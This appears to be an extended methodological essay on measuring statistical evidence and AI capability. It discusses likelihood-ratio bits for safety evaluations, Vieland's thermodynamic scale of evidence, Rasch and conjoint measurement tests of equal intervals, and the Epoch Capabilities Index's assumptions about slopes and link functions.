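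The 520 clean prompts can again serve as an example, with an acceptable rate of 0.05% and "unsafe" meaning a rate of either 0.1% or 1%. The probability of a clean run is 0.77 at the acceptable rate, 0.59 at 0.1% and 0.005 at 1%. An evaluator who thinks that nine in ten unsafe models have the lower rate gets an average probability of 0.54 for "unsafe", so the run provides 0.5 bits of evidence for "acceptable". One who thinks that nine in ten have the higher rate gets an average of 0.064, so the run provides 3.6 bits. The two evaluators agree on the data and the wording of the claim, and may also agree on how likely the model is to be unsafe. Their results differ only because they expect different rates among unsafe models.

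Adding the bits from separate runs can also give the wrong total. Suppose the second evaluator repeats the test with 520 fresh prompts and again sees no harm. The second run adds only 0.5 bits. The first run nearly ruled out the 1% rate, so the "unsafe" hypothesis now consists mostly of the 0.1% rate, under which a clean run is almost as likely as under the acceptable rate. The two runs together provide 4.1 bits, not the 7.2 given by adding 3.6 twice. Good credits the statistician Herman Rubin with reminding him that adding separate weights usually requires both hypotheses to be simple.

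Evaluators could avoid the averaging by using only the unsafe rate that fits the data best. For one clean run, that rate is 0.1%, which gives 0.375 bits. But the result no longer measures how much the odds change, and it favours vague hypotheses, since a claim that covers more rates has more chances to fit. Rubin thought he could not state his prior probabilities at all in such cases.

A developer can still report such a result without choosing the weights for its readers. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, the probability of that result at harm rate *p* is (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰. Publishing this curve lets readers compute the bits of evidence for any pair of rates, or average over the rates with their own weights.

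## The view that evidence needs an absolute scale it does not yet have

In 1972 the statistician A. W. F. Edwards published a book that based statistical inference on likelihood ratios alone, without prior probabilities. In his review, *Likelihood*, Hacking (1972) objected that he knew of no compelling argument that a log-likelihood ratio of a given size "means the same" in two unrelated problems.

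The blog post *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) quotes Hacking's example. Soldiers capture one enemy tank, with serial number 2176, and know that the numbers start at 1. Capturing that tank is 1.38 times as probable if the enemy has built 2,176 tanks as if it has built 3,000, which gives 0.46 bits of support for the smaller total. In the second case, someone measures the width of a grating, with normally distributed errors, to decide between two widths one standard error apart. A reading between the two, 0.18 standard errors from the first, also gives 0.46 bits of support for the first width. Hacking had no inclination to call the support in the two cases equal, so he could not take the figure "as an objective measure of anything".

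Good would have answered that both results multiply the odds by 1.38. But odds start from prior probabilities, which Edwards had given up. He accepted the consequence and made no claim to compare different hypotheses on different data in absolute terms. Royall, however, thought likelihood ratios were comparable across problems, and used simple draws from an urn as his yardstick. Vieland, who works on the statistics of human genetics, agrees with Hacking about the problem but thinks it can be solved. She has spent much of her career looking for a unit of evidence that means the same everywhere.

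### Differences on an ordinal scale

*Absolutely Zero Evidence* (Vieland, 2018) applies Stevens's test to three measures of evidence that researchers use, the p-value, the Bayes factor and the maximum likelihood ratio. The last of these assigns the best-fitting value to anything a hypothesis leaves open. Researchers treat each measure as interchangeable with its logarithm, but taking a logarithm preserves only order, so in practice they treat the measures as ordinal. Yet nearly everyone finds a fall in the p-value from 0.05 to 0.04 less exciting than a fall from 0.04 to 0.001. This compares differences, which an ordinal scale does not support.

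This is a fair complaint about habits, but it doesn't show that the quantities lack a scale. Chemists switch between an acid's concentration and its pH, which is a logarithm, yet concentration is still on a ratio scale. People who count evidence in bits also have a reason to prefer the logarithm, since it lets them add conditionally independent results.

The p-value does not measure evidence on an absolute scale. Vieland and Chang (2018), in *No evidence amalgamation without evidence measurement*, require that combining several measurements give a result on the same scale as the inputs, with the same meaning. They imagine two studies of 40 people each. The first finds a correlation of 0.5 (p = 0.002) and the second a correlation of 0.1 (p = 0.527). Multiplying the p-values can't be right, because the product is never larger than either of them, so a second study could never weaken the case.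 R. A. Fisher's standard method gives a combined p-value of 0.008, and averaging the two correlations first gives 0.007. Both are larger than 0.002, so by either method the second study weakened the evidence. Vieland and Chang are not sure that it did. A blood-type match, for example, is weak evidence, but it does not weaken the case against a suspect whose DNA already matches.

Likelihood ratios between specific hypotheses show that the second study weakened the case for some correlations but not others. With the same normal approximation that Vieland and Chang use, the study provides 4.3 bits for "no correlation" over "a correlation of 0.5", but 0.3 bits for "a correlation of 0.1" over "no correlation". Vieland grants that likelihood ratios between simple hypotheses combine properly. She objects to their unit and, in her later papers, to their zero.

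### Two ways to reach zero

Suppose we want to know whether a coin lands heads with probability 1/4 or 3/4. If we roll a die instead of tossing the coin, we learn nothing about this, and the log-likelihood ratio is zero. The ratio is also zero if we toss the coin and get heads exactly half the time, whether in 2 tosses or 100, because that result is equally probable under both hypotheses. But Vieland argues that 100 such tosses provide a great deal of evidence against both hypotheses, and that the log-likelihood ratio fails to measure this evidence because it stays at zero as the evidence grows.

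Comparing each hypothesis with a third, that the coin is fair, shows where the growing evidence went.

| Tosses, half of them heads | 1/4 against 3/4 | 1/2 against 1/4 (or 3/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ratio 1, 0 bits | ratio 1.33, 0.4 bits |
| 20 | ratio 1, 0 bits | ratio 17.8, 4.2 bits |
| 100 | ratio 1, 0 bits | ratio 1.8 million, 20.8 bits |

A defender of bits can say that the evidence grew only for a comparison the evaluator had not asked about. If the coin's heads-probability must be 1/4 or 3/4, the 100 tosses leave the odds unchanged, and zero bits is the right measure of the evidence. If the probability could be something else, the evaluator left out a hypothesis and should add it.

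Vieland has a second case for this reply. The hypotheses are now that the coin is fair and that it is biased by some unknown amount, so one of them must be true. The share of heads at which the Bayes factor is neutral then depends on the number of tosses. If all biases are equally likely beforehand, it is neutral at about 40 heads in 100 tosses and at about 4,850 in 10,000. If the coin's probability of heads were constant, its share of heads would not keep matching this neutral point as the tosses continued. If the share did keep matching it, people would eventually doubt that the probability was constant, and Vieland counts that doubt as evidence that the Bayes factor misses. But it is again evidence for a hypothesis outside the pair, that the probability drifts. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (Vieland and Seok, 2023), the published version of the paper, is more cautious. It calls the role of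 such information debatable and concludes that, without a general theory of evidence, nobody can say whether the two zeros are the same state.

Vieland and Seok note a resemblance to the "weight" of an argument, which the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote about in 1921. Keynes's weight rises with every relevant piece of data, whether the data raise or lower support for the conclusion. It measures the amount of evidence, while Turing and Good's weight of evidence measures the balance for and against. The two differ as a firm's turnover differs from its profit, since a firm that earned and spent nothing has the same profit as one that earned and spent a million. The coin example shows that bits do not measure Keynes's quantity. This does not make bits a worse measure of the balance, but it is a reason to report something else beside them. The curve of likelihoods over all heads-probabilities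 would do, since it is nearly flat after 2 tosses and has a sharp peak at 1/2 after 100.

### Patterns that a measure of evidence should show

Vieland also starts from that curve, but wants to reduce it to one number. For a coin that is either fair or biased towards tails, tossed *n* times with *x* heads, the likelihood ratio of each heads-probability θ against a fair coin is

LR(θ) = 2ⁿ θˣ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ, for θ from 0 to 1/2

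To find the right number, she asks how evidence behaves in cases where people's intuitions agree, much as early investigators of heat used instruments that showed only whether something had become warmer or colder. She describes four patterns:

- With the same share of heads, more tosses give stronger evidence, whichever hypothesis it favours.
- With the same number of tosses, raising the share of heads from zero first weakens the evidence for bias, and past some transition point strengthens the evidence for fairness.
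- To keep the evidence constant, a change in the share of heads requires a compensating change in the number of tosses.
- Each further batch of the same data adds less. Five tails in a row add more after 2 tails than after 100.

The fourth pattern rules out likelihood ratios and their logarithms. It also contradicts the additivity of bits, since five tails add 5 bits for "always tails" over "fair" no matter how many tails came before. Vieland argues for the pattern by saying that after 100 tails, one more hardly changes our sense of the evidence, "as we are already quite positive that the coin is not fair". That reason is about confidence. Starting from even odds, five more tails raise the probability of "always tails" from 80% to 99.2% if they follow 2 tails, but imperceptibly if they follow 100. Someone who separates evidence from belief, as Good does, can accept the intuition but deny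 that it is about evidence. Much of the disagreement between the two views is about whether to accept this pattern.

The first number Vieland proposed is the curve's peak height divided by the area under the curve. The table gives this quotient for unbroken runs of tails, and also the quotient raised to the power 2/3, the form her thermodynamic theory uses.

| Tails in a row | Bits for "always tails" over "fair" | Peak divided by area | The same to the power 2/3 |
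|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 7 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 101.0 | 21.7 |
| 105 | 105 | 106.0 | 22.4 |

The plain quotient shows the fourth pattern when, for example, 5% of tosses are heads, but not for the runs of tails that Vieland uses to explain it. In those runs, five more tails add 4.6 after 2 tails and 5.0 after 100. With the power of 2/3, they add 1.7 after 2 tails and 0.7 after 100, so the increase shrinks as it should.

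The quotient does not have the desired zero either. In 2023, Vieland and Seok recommended it as a measure that approaches zero when, and only when, the relevant information does. They define it there as the curve's peak divided by its average height. With no tosses, the curve is flat at height 1, so the quotient is 1. It can never be lower, because a peak is never below the average. Taking the logarithm would move this minimum to zero, but it would also change which results count as twice as strong as others.

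### A degree of evidence

*Measurement of statistical evidence on an absolute scale following thermodynamic principles* (Vieland, 2012) uses "absolute scale" to mean a scale whose unit means the same thing along its whole length and in every application. A foot, for example, is the same length whether it is added to one foot or to a hundred, and whether it is used to measure rope or timber. Lord Kelvin called his temperature scale absolute in the same sense. He wanted a degree that did not depend on the substance in the thermometer, and his first such scale had no lowest point.

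Vieland's plan is to take over the mathematics of heat with evidence in the place of temperature. Three properties of the likelihood-ratio curve correspond to properties of a gas:

- the volume *V* is the area under the curve;
- the entropy *S* is the natural logarithm of the curve's peak;
- the evidence *E* is whatever satisfies the equation of an ideal gas, *S* = 1.5 log *E* + log *V*.

Solving for *E* gives the peak divided by the area, to the power 2/3. A pressure, *P* = *E*/*V*, completes the set.

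The degree comes from an argument about ideal heat engines. Such an engine takes in heat at a high temperature, does work by expanding, gives up some heat at a low temperature and returns to its starting state. The ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given up depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. Kelvin could therefore define one temperature as twice another if an ideal engine running between them takes in twice the heat it gives up. Vieland puts the curve through the same cycle. New data supply "evidential heat", which changes the area under the curve, and pressure times change in area counts as work. One level of evidence is twice another if the cycle between them takes in twice the evidential heat it gives up. She calculates the ratio for a cycle between *E* = 1 and *E* = 2 and for another between *E* = 2 and *E* = 4, and it is the same for both.

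For this construction, Vieland postulates that coin-tossing data obey the ideal-gas equation. She also assumes a counterpart of the conservation of energy, and introduces evidential heat as the quantity that makes it hold. The counterpart of the second law of thermodynamics is unfinished, because it is unclear what an irreversible process would be for evidence. She expects the usefulness of these laws to justify them, as it did in physics.

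The constant 1.5 is a more specific weakness. It is the value for a gas of single atoms, and Vieland at first adopted it without a statistical reason. She gives as one reason not to worry that the engine argument holds whatever the constant is. That is reassuring in physics, where people can measure the temperature of a gas without knowing its constant, but *E* is calculated from the constant. With a constant of 1.5, seven tails in a row give evidence 1.8 times as strong as two do. With 2.5, the value for a gas of paired atoms, the ratio is 1.4. Both versions pass the engine test, so passing it doesn't establish how many times as strong one result is as another. Kelvin's successors could also check their calculations against good air thermometers. Evidence has no equivalent yet, though Vieland hopes that theory and measure will gradually correct each other.

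### Coins, dice and genes

The original formula failed when the question was whether a coin was fair or biased in either direction, because it could never yield evidence for fairness. Vieland and Seok (2015), in *Statistical Evidence Measured on a Properly Calibrated Scale Across Nested and Nonnested Hypothesis Comparisons*, fixed this by subtracting a correction from the area. The new equation has the form of the Van der Waals equation, which physicists use for gases whose particles take up space and attract one another. They also let the constant vary with the type of comparison, much as statisticians adjust for degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of values a hypothesis leaves open). With these changes, they produced a first version of the table the programme aims for, which lists equally strong results from different questions.

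| Question about the coin | Tails in a row for *E* = 4 | Tails in a row for *E* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards tails, or fair? | 7.0 | 21.8 |
| Biased towards tails, or towards heads? | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Biased either way, or fair? | 15.2 | 67.3 |
| Any heads-probability, or one between 0.4 and 0.6? | 20.5 | 106.6 |

The table's reliability depends on a correction that Vieland and Seok found by informed trial and error, and on a baseline for the constant that they chose "somewhat arbitrarily". In the second row, the constant is 1, so a run of *n* tails gives *E* = *n* + 1 and each further tail adds exactly one degree, which breaks the fourth pattern.

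Vieland and Seok (2016), in *Statistical Evidence Measured on a Properly Calibrated Scale for Multinomial Hypothesis Comparisons*, extended the measure to dice with any number of sides. They also replaced the correction with a simpler one, because the old one had moved the evidence the wrong way in some cases. For a three-sided die, there are many results at which the evidence tips from "biased" to "fair", and they found that *E* is nearly the same at all of them, between 3.645 and 3.651 for 50 throws. They had not built this regularity in, and they take it as support for the hypothesis that *E* is properly calibrated. The regularity is striking, but it concerns a single question at a single sample size, and it does not show that 4 degrees of evidence about a die equal 4 degrees about a coin. The value at the tipping point also rises to 7.5 for 500 throws, so a result that favours neither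 side can score higher than one that clearly favours bias.

Vieland and Seok's example from genetics shows how much their measure differs from the familiar ones. To find out whether a position on the genome lies near a disease gene, geneticists count the offspring in which the two have separated. The expected share is one half if the two are unlinked and lower if they are linked. The example uses two hypothetical data sets, with counts of 17 of 50 and 32 of 85. The maximum likelihood ratios for linkage are almost equal, at 13.5 and 13.8. Vieland and Seok's measure gives 6.1 for the first and 7.8 for the second, but the second lies beyond the transition point, so they interpret it as evidence *against* linkage.

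Dividing Vieland and Seok's figure of 13.8 by their 7.8 gives an area of 1.77 under the second curve. The curve covers an interval of length one half, so its average height is about 3.5. If every rate below one half is equally likely given linkage, this average is the Bayes factor: the second result is about 3.5 times as probable with linkage as without it. Anyone who starts from those assumptions should therefore become more confident of linkage. The Bayes factor and Vieland and Seok's measure disagree about which hypothesis the data favour, which is a much bigger problem than a disagreement about units. Vieland and Seok would blame the Bayes factor, but it follows from the rules of probability, while their transition point rests on intuitions about coins and a formula chosen to fit those intuitions.

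### Relative belief

In *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, the statistician Michael Evans uses one of the rival measures described earlier, the ratio of a hypothesis's new probability to its old one, which he calls the relative belief ratio. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. He reports the strength of that evidence separately, as the probability, given the data, that the true value has a ratio no higher than the hypothesis's.

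Vieland's coin example shows how the ratio gives the direction of the evidence and a separate probability gives its strength. The coin's probability of heads is initially equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. After two tosses with one head, the ratio for 1/4 is 0.9, which is evidence against 1/4, but the evidence is weak because the probability that measures strength is 60%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, that probability is about one in 900,000, and the evidence against 1/4 is overwhelming. If 1/4 and 3/4 are the only candidates, the ratio is 1 for both of them in both cases, just as the log-likelihood ratio is zero.

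The relative belief ratio has no common unit, because its maximum depends on the hypothesis's initial probability. It can't exceed 2 for a hypothesis that started at 50%, so a ratio of 2 is proof in that case but a modest result for a hypothesis that started at 1%. Vieland and Seok object that in their simplest coin problem the ratio is proportional to the area under the curve, which lacks the patterns they require, but this is a problem only for those who accept those patterns.

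### What a common degree would allow

Vieland says she aims to compare the strength of evidence across study designs, types of data and biomedical applications. If the same unit of evidence also applied to tests of AI systems, an evaluator could say that a red-teaming result supports its conclusion twice as strongly as a coding test supports a different one. Anyone who shares Hacking's doubt would not accept that comparison if it were made in bits. The shared unit would still not let the evaluator add the two strengths together, and Vieland leaves open how degrees of evidence from separate data sets combine.

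The existing formulas cannot answer the questions safety evaluators ask. They require hypotheses that together cover every possible value and that are arranged around a fair coin or a fair die. Comparing a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05% meets neither condition. Even Vieland's own example of 1/4 against 3/4 does not qualify, because those two hypotheses do not cover every possible value. She and Seok suspect that removing these limits will take a deeper theory of the symmetries involved. By 2023 they were saying that the absolute scale still needed a theory of evidence, and that it was hard to convince statisticians of the need for one.

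## The view that statistical models give scores equal intervals

Researchers in school testing faced the problem of unequal intervals long before AI evaluators did. Some school systems judge teachers by how much their pupils' scores rise. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, points out that this works only if a rise from 15 to 20 is the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30. Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up also requires equal intervals.

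Researchers usually try to give scores equal intervals by using latent trait models, which estimate test takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. Educational testers call the theory of these models item response theory. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published its simplest model in 1960.

### The Rasch model and chess ratings

Let *p* be the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b*. The Rasch model states that

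ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = θ − *b*

Suppose an AI model has ability 1 and attempts two tasks, of difficulty 0 and 2. Its log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty, or 1 and −1, so it solves the tasks 73% and 27% of the time. If its ability rises to 2, the rates become 88% and 50%. The gains are 15 and 23 percentage points, but the odds of success grow by a factor of 2.72 on both tasks. The statistical model's intervals are equal in the sense that one unit of ability adds one unit to the log-odds of success on every task and for every test-taker.

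When two test-takers attempt the same task, the difference between their log-odds is θ_A − θ_B, because the difficulty cancels. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. It means that a comparison of two test-takers doesn't depend on the tasks, and a comparison of two tasks doesn't depend on who attempts them. Among tasks that exactly one of the two test-takers solves, the odds that the solver is A are e^(θ_A − θ_B), whatever the difficulties. If A alone solves 60 tasks and B alone solves 20, the estimated difference in ability is ln 3, or about 1.1 units. Adding easy tasks that both solve would change their percentages but not this estimate.

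Chess ratings use the same mathematics. In the Bradley-Terry model of contests, each player has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). The log-odds of A winning are then ln *s*_A − ln *s*_B, which is the Rasch equation with the task as player B and solving it as a win. The Elo system rescales the logarithm so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, which makes one Rasch unit about 174 Elo points. Leaderboards that rank chatbots by people's votes between pairs of answers usually use this model too.

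Strengths and their logarithms are different types of scale. Strength has a true zero, since a player of zero strength always loses, and doubling it doubles the odds against every opponent. The logarithm has equal intervals and an arbitrary zero. If three successive AI models have strengths of 1, 2 and 4, progress was steady on the logarithmic scale but accelerated on the strength scale. No set of results can show which description is right, because both scales fit any results equally well. Users of the Rasch model choose the logarithm because it turns the model into a subtraction.

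### What the data have to show

Converting scores to log-odds doesn't show that they have equal intervals, because an evaluator can convert any scores this way. Luce and Tukey's theory of additive conjoint measurement sets out what would show it for outcomes that depend on two factors. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) applies the theory to the ability of test-takers and the easiness of tasks. If some order-preserving rescaling turns each success rate in a table into the sum of a test-taker's ability and a task's easiness, the order of the rates must satisfy several conditions.

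The first condition, single cancellation, requires that a test-taker who does better than another on one task does better on all of them, and that tasks keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. Double cancellation is less obvious, so the table illustrates it with invented success rates for three AI models.

| | Hard test | Medium test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 45% |
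| Model B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Model C | 55% | 60% | 80% |

These rates pass single cancellation, since C beats B and B beats A on every test. Suppose each rate reflects the model's ability plus the test's easiness. A does better on the medium test than B does on the hard one, so the step in easiness from hard to medium must be larger than the step in ability from A to B. B does better on the easy test than C does on the medium one, so the step from medium to easy must be larger than the step from B to C. Together, the step from hard to easy must be larger than the step from A to C. A should therefore do better on the easy test than C does on the hard one, but A gets 45% and C gets 55%. No choice of abilities and easinesses can reproduce this order, whether the evaluator uses log-odds or any other rescaling.

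If C had scored 40% on the hard test, the order would have been possible. For example, abilities of 0, 2 and 3.5 and easinesses of 0, 2.5 and 4.2 would produce sums in that order.

Equal intervals come from comparisons of this kind, which measure steps in ability against steps in easiness. With three models and three tests, many sets of numbers fit the comparisons. As evaluators add tests of finely graded difficulty, fewer sets fit, until in the ideal case evaluators can choose only the zero and the unit, as on any interval scale.

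### Tests on real scores

Perline and his colleagues checked two sets of data. One covered 490 released prisoners and nine yes-or-no facts about each that a parole board used to predict success on parole. The other came from an intelligence test given to 1,094 Danish military recruits, which Rasch had used as an example. Of the three-by-three tables that could show a violation in the more demanding direction, 24% showed one in the parole data and 11% in the recruits' data. An earlier study of loudness had found rates between 0.2% and 2.6%.

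They also had a computer search for the order-preserving rescaling that made each table most nearly additive. The resulting abilities correlated 0.997 with the Rasch abilities in the parole data and 0.990 in the recruits' data, so log-odds were close to the best available choice. However, the parole correlation compares only eight groups of people, and two rising sequences of eight numbers usually correlate highly. The parole correlation was also the higher of the two, even though the parole data fitted the additive model worse.

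Success rates contain sampling error, so even data that follow the Rasch model perfectly will produce some violations. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, deal with this by simulation. They fitted the Rasch model to 1,000 people's answers to 24 mathematics questions from a Swedish university admissions test and generated 100 artificial data sets from the fitted model. They then counted violations in the real and artificial data, after allowing for sampling error. The violation rate was 8.1% in the real data. The artificial sets averaged 5.4%, and none exceeded 6.9%. Student and Read therefore rejected an interval scale for this test, even though the usual Rasch fit statistics looked good.

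The admissions test may never have been meant to have equal intervals, but *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) studied a reading test that was. According to Student and Read, the reading test's violation rate was more than twice that of comparable simulated data. The practical damage may be modest. Domingue's 2012 dissertation of the same title found that fitting the Rasch model to some unsuitable data squeezes the estimates together at low abilities, but that the effect was small in simulated comparisons of schools and teaching programmes.

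Such tests need a lot of data. With 250 simulated test-takers, Student and Read's method detected only 6 of 100 data sets that badly violated the Rasch model, while with 1,000 it detected 97. Few benchmarks have results for a thousand AI models. But AI evaluators can observe a model's success rate on each task directly, because a language model can attempt the same task a hundred times with no memory of its earlier attempts. Perline and his colleagues had to pool people with equal total scores, because they could not ask a person the same question many times and get independent answers.

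The method requires that models sometimes fail tasks they can solve. If each model solved each task either always or never, every rate would be 0% or 100%, and the table would give only an order. But too much randomness hides the pattern. The psychologist Norman Cliff wrote in 1993 that the evidence for interval scales from test data was not compelling "because of the amount of error involved". *Is Error Fatal to Interval Measurement?*, a reply from the Rasch school, likens his demand for empirical proof to Campbell's case against psychological measurement.

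### Michell's charge and the Rasch school's answer

The psychologist Joel Michell has more broadly accused psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, of assuming an empirical hypothesis instead of testing it. The hypothesis is that ability itself has an additive structure, which equal intervals require, and Michell holds that it could be false. A program that fits a latent trait model will report abilities to two decimal places even if there is no quantity for them to measure.

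Rasch's followers answer that they do hold data to a standard. When a model fits the data poorly, most statisticians look for a more flexible one. The Rasch school keeps the model, because they believe it expresses what measurement requires, and changes the test. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which develops a physics test using this approach, states that misfit calls for revising the test, not the model. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same rule to evaluating language models. *Sophisticated Statistics Cannot Compensate for Method Effects If Quantifiable Structure Is Compromised* also prefers fitting data to models, though it allows that fitting models to data can be informative when a theory is in its early stages.

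Removing misfitting questions is a reasonable way to build an instrument, just as a thermometer maker rejects tubes of uneven width. But it does not fully answer Michell. If test developers keep removing questions that misfit, the remaining ones will fit, at least on the data used to select them. Writing new questions to the same specification and checking whether they also fit would test the hypothesis more fairly. This check matters because the reading test was designed to produce equal intervals but did not. Removing questions can also change what a test measures. If the debugging tasks in a coding test are the ones that misfit, removing them leaves a test of coding without debugging.

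### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known latent trait scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind researchers. For an AI model with capability *C* and a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

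The log-odds of the expected score are therefore α(*C* − *D*). If α were 1 for every benchmark, this would be the Rasch equation applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so the fit estimates them together. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks. If models that get about half of an older benchmark right get about a tenth of a newer one right, the curve shows how much harder the newer one is. Models tested only on newer benchmarks can then be placed on the same scale as models tested only on older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, by minimizing the squared errors with a small penalty on extreme values.

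The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. The original version set both the zero and the unit by giving the language benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is Bayesian. It starts with broad ranges for the unknown values and uses the scores to narrow these to the combinations that remain plausible. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. A model qualifies if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. Epoch then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index of 130 and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one ECI point a twentieth of the gap between them. Those two values have no uncertainty because they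 are fixed by definition, and every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

Epoch AI says that absolute scores on its index are meaningless by themselves but that the scale is linear. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Other measures that people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When Epoch launched it, for instance, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

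People's impressions have not always matched these intervals. The Rosetta Stone fit puts the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 of its original units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1.0, although many people found the later jump less impressive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the many notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made GPT-5 seem less impressive, and that its estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if impressions depend on how often companies release models, they can't confirm that the index's intervals are equal.

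### Unequal slopes

Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

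The last row follows from the equation. Going from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds by 2.77, and dividing 2.77 by the slopes gives 35 and 13 points.

Unequal slopes break the Rasch property that a point has the same effect on every test. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. The table also violates single cancellation, because the order of difficulty depends on the model's index. WeirdML is the easier benchmark at an index of 140, but ARC-AGI is easier at 150. The theorem that derives equal intervals from order in an additive table therefore does not apply.

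Unequal slopes do not by themselves rule out an interval scale. If Epoch's equation is correct, equal gains in ECI still produce equal gains in log-odds on any one benchmark, wherever the model starts. If one gap between two AI models is twice another in ECI, it is also twice as large in log-odds on WeirdML, ARC-AGI and every other benchmark. An interval scale has to preserve these ratios of differences. Unequal slopes do make the claim harder to check, since the cancellation tests above apply to additive tables. Student and Read leave for future work an extension to models with unequal slopes, which would use a more general theory called polynomial conjoint measurement.

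The index also loses its specific objectivity because of the slopes. The estimated gap between two AI models depends on which benchmarks they were tested on and on the slopes the fit gives those benchmarks. Those slopes depend in turn on the scores of all the other models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model's index can shift slightly when new results for other models arrive, even if its own scores stay the same.

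A strict follower of Rasch would keep only benchmarks with nearly equal slopes. That might give a better scale, but benchmarks would be chosen for their statistical behaviour rather than for whether people care about the tasks. The scale would also still measure the ability to answer benchmark questions, which may differ from ability in real work.

### The link function

The more serious objection is that the intervals depend on which curve is chosen to turn capability into an expected score. On a single benchmark, the S-shaped logistic curve makes the difference in capability between scores of 80% and 90% exactly twice as large as the difference between 50% and 60%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two differences are equal.

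*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted both a logistic curve and a clipped line and found that they predict held-out scores about equally well. The logistic curve accounts for 86.4% of the variation in scores and the clipped line for 86.8%. The choice between them matters because they differ by a factor of two on the size of some steps, but the scores are too sparse and noisy to settle it.

The effect on the index is smaller than that factor suggests. A model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of another, so its estimated capability averages over different parts of the curve. Changing the curve for all benchmarks together therefore probably preserves the general upward trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, which contains no information about intervals. This is reassuring for broad comparisons, but it also means that a graph of the index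 can look orderly even if its intervals are wrong. Claims about the size of a particular gap, or about a change of pace, depend much more on the choice of curve.

Conjoint measurement offers a partial defence. As Perline and his colleagues note, the theory does not specify the rescaling, and a curve based on the normal distribution is as additive as the logistic one. If all benchmarks share one curve and differ only in difficulty, enough data would reveal both the curve and the intervals. The defence requires that the benchmarks share a curve, but it matters less whether that curve is logistic.

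Without a common shape for the benchmarks' curves, however, the scores give only an order. If someone replaced the ECI with an index that doubles for every 10 ECI points, and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but a steady gain of 10 points a year would become a doubling every year. The only evidence against the new index would be that its curves no longer have the same shape, and this counts only if there was a reason to expect a common shape. Mokken scaling, a psychometric method that assumes only that scores rise with ability, orders the test-takers but gives no intervals.

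Benchmarks as different as science questions, chess puzzles and long programming tasks may not follow the same curve relating ability to score. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the answer key can keep the best possible score below 100%. Evaluators can adjust for known floors and ceilings, but tasks that require many steps in a row may still respond to ability differently from tasks that require one. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* observes that scores usually follow a rough S-curve as training computation grows and as time passes. That supports the logistic link only if ability rises steadily with the logarithm of computation or with time, and people use the index partly to find out whether progress is steady.

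### Sharper benchmarks and the acceleration of 2024

The assumption of equal intervals matters most for the prominent finding that leading models have begun to improve faster. In the Rosetta Stone data, they improved by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. The change came shortly before the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

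Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Even if ability had risen at a constant rate, scores on steeper benchmarks would have climbed faster, and a fit that underestimated the new slopes would have shown an acceleration in ability. These fits pull slopes towards a common value to avoid extreme estimates from few scores. Without this adjustment, the newer slopes come out about twice as steep as the older ones.

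If the true ratio of slopes is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, progress on the newer benchmarks looks 1.33 times as fast as it was. Correcting for this would reduce an acceleration factor of 1.95 to nearly 1.5. This rough calculation assumes a logistic curve, though, and the slopes themselves depend on that assumption.

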